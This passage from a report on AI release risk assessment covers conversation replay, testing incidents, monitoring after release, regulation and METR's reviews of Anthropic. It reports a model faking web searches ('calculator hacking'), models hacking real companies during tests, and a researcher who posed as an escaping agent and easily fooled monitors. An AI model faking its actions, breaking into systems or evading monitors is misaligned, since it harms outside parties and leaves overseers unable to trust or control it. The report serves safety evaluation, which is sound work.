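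So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI group's true rate could have been about a quarter of the other group's or more than twice as high. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. By a standard approximation, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

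Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the others completed the step. When they pooled all five tasks in an analysis added after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

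The time saved matters in the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, in which AI raises risk by letting people get further before they give up. An attacker might persist for much longer than eight weeks, but the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps.

The trial measured help from models without filters, so its results bear on baseline risk. They are a good reason not to convert a score of 88% on laboratory questions directly into a number of successful attacks, but a much weaker reason to lower the rating of a model released in late 2026. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, work better with specialised tools and have more experienced users. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

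Nobody yet knows how much a current model would help a determined beginner. Repeating the trial with current models would help answer this, but the trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish, which is longer than a company can wait before each release. A more practical approach is to run such trials regularly and use them to calibrate the quicker tests, with a wide margin for model improvements since the last trial.

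### Replaying real conversations

Developers can narrow the difference between test requests and real ones by taking the requests from people who used an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
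2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then count how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
4. After release, measure the same behaviours in the same way in real conversations, and compare.

They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Four of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

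| Kind of reply | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The first forecast was exactly right. The forecasts for hate and extremism were in the right direction but too low, and the harassment rate was forecast to fall but rose. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

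OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts in 7. This makes sense because such prompts can show that a failure is possible but are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter it.

Replay did not clearly beat the even simpler method of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half. Developers most need forecasts for those categories, but they can't know beforehand which categories will change that much.

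The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the system that generated the test replies and the real product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer that tests a slightly different product from the one it releases can therefore get a badly wrong forecast, even with realistic requests.

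The forecasts were also not made entirely in advance, because the researchers improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out. However, they finalised the new forecasts before looking at the results.

Replay also reduces evaluation awareness. When another copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, but it did so for only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Developers who want to know how a model behaves without evaluation awareness should probably use replay alongside their purpose-built tests.

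Outside evaluators could replay public conversations to check roughly whether a company's figures are plausible. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### What old conversations cannot cover

Replaying a sample of conversations is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. If testers find no failures in that sample, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three in a million. An app with 10 million conversations a day could still have about 30 failures a day. Testers therefore also need to look for these failures by deliberately attacking the model.

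Replay also works best when the new release resembles the old one. Before July, Meta could have replayed Meta AI chats to forecast how Muse Spark 1.1 would behave in the app, but it would have learned little from them about how customers would use the API. A developer that publishes the weights cannot check its forecast against later conversations. Williams and colleagues' main experiment excluded API traffic and conversations with attached files, and they warn against assuming that their results would hold if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

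Tool use is hard to reproduce in tests because each action can change what happens next. A coding agent may edit a file, run a program and then react to an error. Testers cannot easily recreate every outside system, and they should not run an untested model on live ones. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the tools, giving it the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%.

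Even a realistic simulation can leave out important effects. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar check for customer service agents. The check can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and it caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before customers encountered them. But it replaces any tool that changes something with a stand-in, so it cannot show the real system's response, delays or side effects. If an agent issues a refund twice, the stand-in may accept both requests without anyone losing money. Testers can let the agent read from real systems and use dummy accounts for actions that change something, but some uncertainty will remain until real customers use it.

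Connecting a test to the outside world can itself be dangerous. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed in August 2026 that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test because a misconfiguration by the evaluator Irregular gave it internet access. The Information's sources named the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

Claude models broke into real systems in four similar incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how the models act on false information than of how they would treat systems they knew to be real. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet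 access, in which one of the four incidents occurred. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests and has strengthened its isolation and monitoring. These changes protect outsiders but make the tests less like a release in which customers can connect the model to the internet. Evaluators can recover some realism by using detailed copies of real networks. Before they start, they should check from outside the test environment that it is sealed.

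## Checking again after release

A release can exceed its risk threshold even if the model's weights don't change. Suppose a company approved a chat app in February because the model could do little for scammers beyond writing their messages. In March, the company lets users connect a browser, so the model can also fill in the forms for opening accounts. In April, the app launches in countries with many scam centres. In May, somebody posts a jailbreak that beginners can copy. By the summer, free software lets people run hundreds of copies of the model at a tenth of the earlier cost, so scammers can afford to pursue victims who have little money. The February assessment may have been right at the time, but it didn't cover these changes.

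An incident can also show that the threat scenarios were incomplete. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), an OpenAI agent hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing the agent, and the hack surprised officials. A developer whose hacking scenarios all began with a hostile user would have to add one in which nobody intends harm.

Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of its classifiers, the AI filters that look for dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

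### Small rollouts and the signals to watch

A developer could organise its checks after release like this:

1. Write down what the approval assumed, such as which tools the model can use, who can get access, what an attack costs and which jailbreaks people know about.
2. Give the release to a small share of users first.
3. Watch for signs that an assumption no longer holds.
4. Retest as soon as those signs meet a condition chosen before launch.
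5. Limit the damage in the meantime, with anything from a tighter filter to withdrawal.

A small rollout limits the harm a mistake can do and lets the developer find fairly common problems. Like a replay of old conversations, it is a poor way to find rare problems. In an app with 10 million conversations a day, a week-long trial on 1% of them covers only 700,000. The trial may also miss the most dangerous users. If 50 gangs each have a 1% chance of being in it, there is about a 60% chance that it includes none of them.

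Developers can partly make up for this by paying people to attack the product. Meta's staff used its personal agent, Muse, from early 2026. Security researchers then attacked it in a private bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. When Meta launched the agent in September, it opened the programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000, as Sheasha describes.

Meta makes a preliminary risk assessment before some controlled deployments (trials on a small share of users). If the assessment shows materially more risk than Meta had previously found, the company adds safeguards before the trial begins. But Meta requires this assessment only for a model that is reasonably likely to be more capable than earlier ones. A version that is no more capable but refuses fewer dangerous requests could therefore go to a million people without a preliminary assessment, although Meta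 would have to publish a full one if a closed or open release followed.

The signals available depend on the kind of release.

| | App | API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer can observe** | Requests, answers, tool use and patterns across an account | The same for each customer, plus any fine-tuning jobs, but often not the customer's own users | Download counts and altered versions that people publish |
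| **What others may report** | Complaints from users, bug reports, police inquiries | The same, plus abuse that customers find | Findings from police, security companies, researchers and firms that host the model |
| **How the developer can respond** | Tighten filters, ban accounts, remove a tool, restore an older version, withdraw the model | The same, plus cut off a customer or stop fine-tuning | Warn defenders, stop offering the file, hold back the next model |

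A developer may have good reasons to collect less data than it could. Each user of Meta's Muse agent has a separate virtual computer that holds their data, and Meta takes only limited data out of it, though classifiers still inspect the model's inputs and outputs. Collecting less is better for privacy, but it probably leaves investigators with less past data to examine when they discover a new kind of misuse.

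When a model's weights are published, the developer sees almost nothing of how people use it, so it has to rely on further tests. It can repeat the hostile fine-tuning every few months with the newest tools and check whether the resulting model crosses the risk threshold. If it does, the developer can't recall the model, but it can warn the people who defend the likely targets.

Before launch, developers should decide what would trigger a retest, because they have less reason then to explain away a bad signal. In the fraud scenario, a company might retest if it adds a tool that can move money, if someone reproduces a universal jailbreak, if the cost of running the model halves, or if police connect the product to a large scam. Meta promises to keep monitoring whether its safeguards work, but it doesn't publish any signal levels that would force a retest.

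The faster a harm could happen, the faster the developer has to respond. If a new tool lets people empty bank accounts within hours, the developer should turn it off before finding out exactly how risky it is. If the misuse would take months to cause serious harm, a tighter filter may be enough while the tests run. A response can also go beyond changes to one product. X-Risk Daily reports that, in response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

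### When the number of flags doubles

Suppose that, out of every million conversations in an app, a filter flags 300 as possible fraud. The company then adds a browser tool and updates the filter in the same week. Flags rise to 600 per million. These invented figures show two explanations that fit equally well:

| Per million conversations | Before | After, if misuse rose | After, if detection improved |
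|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fraud attempts | 200 | 700 | 200 |
| Share of attempts that the filter catches | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Attempts flagged | 120 | 420 | 180 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 180 | 180 | 420 |
| **Total flags** | **300** | **600** | **600** |
| Attempts missed | 80 | 280 | 20 |

The total number of flags can't show whether misuse rose or detection improved. If misuse rose, the filter now misses more than three times as many fraud attempts as before, but if detection improved, it misses a quarter as many.

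The company can find out by running the old filter on the new conversations. It would flag about 600 per million if misuse rose and about 300 if only the filter changed. People can also review a random sample of flagged conversations. About 70% would be real fraud attempts if misuse rose and 30% if only the filter changed. Reviewing random unflagged conversations would help much less, because even if misuse rose, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about three fraud attempts.

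The company could have avoided this confusion by keeping the filter the same and giving the tool to a random half of the users in a small trial. If the tool doubled the flag rate, the company would expect about 30 flags without the tool and 60 with it from 100,000 conversations in each half, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With 10,000 conversations in each half, it would expect about three and six, which chance could easily explain. The company would also need to check that a single gang had not produced most of the extra flags.

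Suppose the company had decided to retest if actual fraud attempts rose by half. Under the first explanation, attempts rose from 200 to 700, so the company would have to retest. Under the second, it would not, but it would still have to correct its original assessment if it had assumed that the old filter caught everything, because that filter flagged only 120 of the 200 attempts.

A count of attempts also leaves out how much harm each one can do. The same 200 scammers may steal far more once the model can open accounts for them, so the company should have tested the new tool before launch, regardless of how the number of flags changed afterwards.

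Flags may fall because attackers have learned to disguise their requests or because the filter has broken, so a fall doesn't prove that the product is safer. A company can detect a broken filter by regularly sending known dangerous requests through the live product and confirming that the filter catches them. Such a check might have shortened Anthropic's eleven-month gap.

### Who decides what is "material"

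Meta publishes a new preparedness report when it releases a frontier model trained from scratch. It also publishes one when an update crosses a risk threshold, uses substantially more computing power, or makes "significant changes that materially increase capabilities" in a risk area. These changes might include new tools, agent scaffolds and the ability to handle images or sound. Meta also promises to update an existing report for major incidents and for releases with more affordances.

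Meta exempts "non-material" changes. It presumes that the changed model has the same risk grade as the original and requires at least equivalent safeguards. This applies even if the change increases a dangerous capability.

Some exemption of this kind is necessary, because a company that had to run every test after every small fix would either waste a lot of effort or stop making small fixes. But new tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning can be material or non-material under Meta's definition, depending on how much they increase the model's abilities. Often the only way to measure that increase is to test the model, and Meta doesn't require a test before it treats a change as non-material.

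Meta also doesn't say who decides whether a deployment needs a new report. It is probably the Director of Alignment and Risk, who is responsible for the preparedness reports. If so, the Chief AI Officer, who approves deployments, would also supervise that decision.

Small updates can add up to a large change even if it is reasonable to judge each one immaterial. The model in the earlier example had an 8% success rate per attempt and a pass@10 of about 57%. If each update improves the success rate per attempt by a tenth, pass@10 rises by only about three or four percentage points each time. After five updates it is just under 75%, Meta's trigger for harder tests, and after six it is 78%. If Meta compared each version only with the one before, it might never see a change large enough to call material.

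Meta can solve this by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed. It already does something similar for computing power, measuring the increase since the last version with a published report. It could do the same for capabilities by running the simple hacking challenges and a short biology test after every change to the model or its tools. A low score would justify keeping the old grade. Meta would need to run the full assessment only when the total increase passed a published limit.

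### What the law requires after release

The EU's Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act create duties that continue after release.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
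| **Updates** | When new evidence undermines the case for accepting the risk, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models | Yearly review of the company's framework, and a new report for a substantially modified model | Broadly similar to California's |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

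The EU Code has the most detailed rules on monitoring. It requires signatories to gather evidence after release about how their models behave and how people use them. Its examples of reasons to update a risk report include giving a model new tools or more computing power when it answers, either of which could change the risk without further training. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in July 2025, but the AI Act still requires the company to assess risks and report serious incidents.

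California relies more on companies' own rules. A large developer decides for itself which changes to a model are substantial enough to require a new report, but it must explain how it decides, and it can face a penalty for failing to follow its published framework.

All three sets of rules also cover models that companies use only internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers must make plans for managing the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. California requires companies to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In its framework, Meta also promises to give relevant authorities such summaries "as appropriate".

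Checks should cover internal use because it usually comes before public release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, so checks that began at the public launch would have missed that period. Maheshwari and colleagues, who note this early access, propose a standard under which a developer would write a new risk report and argue that the model is safe to deploy whenever the developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

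A law that holds companies to their published promises may also encourage them to promise less. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing, alongside its main safety policy, a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when tests change every few months, but it can make it harder for a regulator to decide whether a company has broken its own rules.

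The state duties may change. According to Calvin's criticism, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can do some checks without permission, such as trying to jailbreak an app, testing a model through its API, and comparing a company's reports with what it promised to publish. If the weights are public, they can also fine-tune the model and test it almost as thoroughly as its developer can. But they need the company's cooperation to count the flagged conversations in an app, inspect a model that only employees use, or confirm that a change was too small to need a new report.

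METR had that cooperation in February and March 2026, when it ran a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

Inside access can reveal weaknesses that no outside test would find. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as an AI agent trying to escape the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning a company can monitor, would find it very hard to do the same. This protection depends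 on being able to read a model's reasoning.

Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find its own mistakes. While gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed, and those transcripts led it to the fourth incident.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

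They were much more critical of the argument in the report, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their reason for agreeing affects how long the rating can last. Strong safeguards might also keep the risk low for a somewhat more capable model, but if the risk was low because the model's ability was limited, the rating may not hold for the next model. In July, Anthropic was already using an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, its strongest public model.

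The next model may also arrive sooner than past experience suggests. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the earlier pace, a risk review every six months would cover as much progress as a yearly one did before.

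The October review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and its comments didn't change the conclusions.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but it was persuaded by evidence from after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Evidence from after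 a release can therefore support a rating as well as undermine it, though public reports are little help in assessing a model that only the company's staff can use.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic may therefore have judged the risk correctly but missed a signal that was meant to prompt closer scrutiny.

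### Wider access and the reasons for redaction

METR had far more access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

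Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a safety review that helped competitors build powerful models faster could increase the risk it was meant to measure. Meta also reserves the right to redact trade secrets from its reports.

But the same secrecy can make a result look more reassuring than it is. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was accurate as a central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and including it seems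 unlikely to have helped a competitor.

METR's terms limit this problem by letting it disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

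In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic to provide a real check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor. He also objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that governments place inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

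In October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. This addresses part of the criticism about access and independence, but it does not give METR the power to stop a release or to stay if Anthropic ends the agreement.

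METR's reviews have been useful even though, as Gyges points out, METR cannot act as a regulator. They exposed weak arguments and an optimistic public summary, and prompted the search that uncovered another security incident. A government body with a legal right to see the evidence could add the authority that METR lacks. Companies could give that body commercially sensitive details in confidence and leave them out of public reports, much as Maheshwari and colleagues propose for information about insider threats. The public reports should still include each risk rating, its uncertainty, the main reason for the rating and the changes that would require a new assessment.
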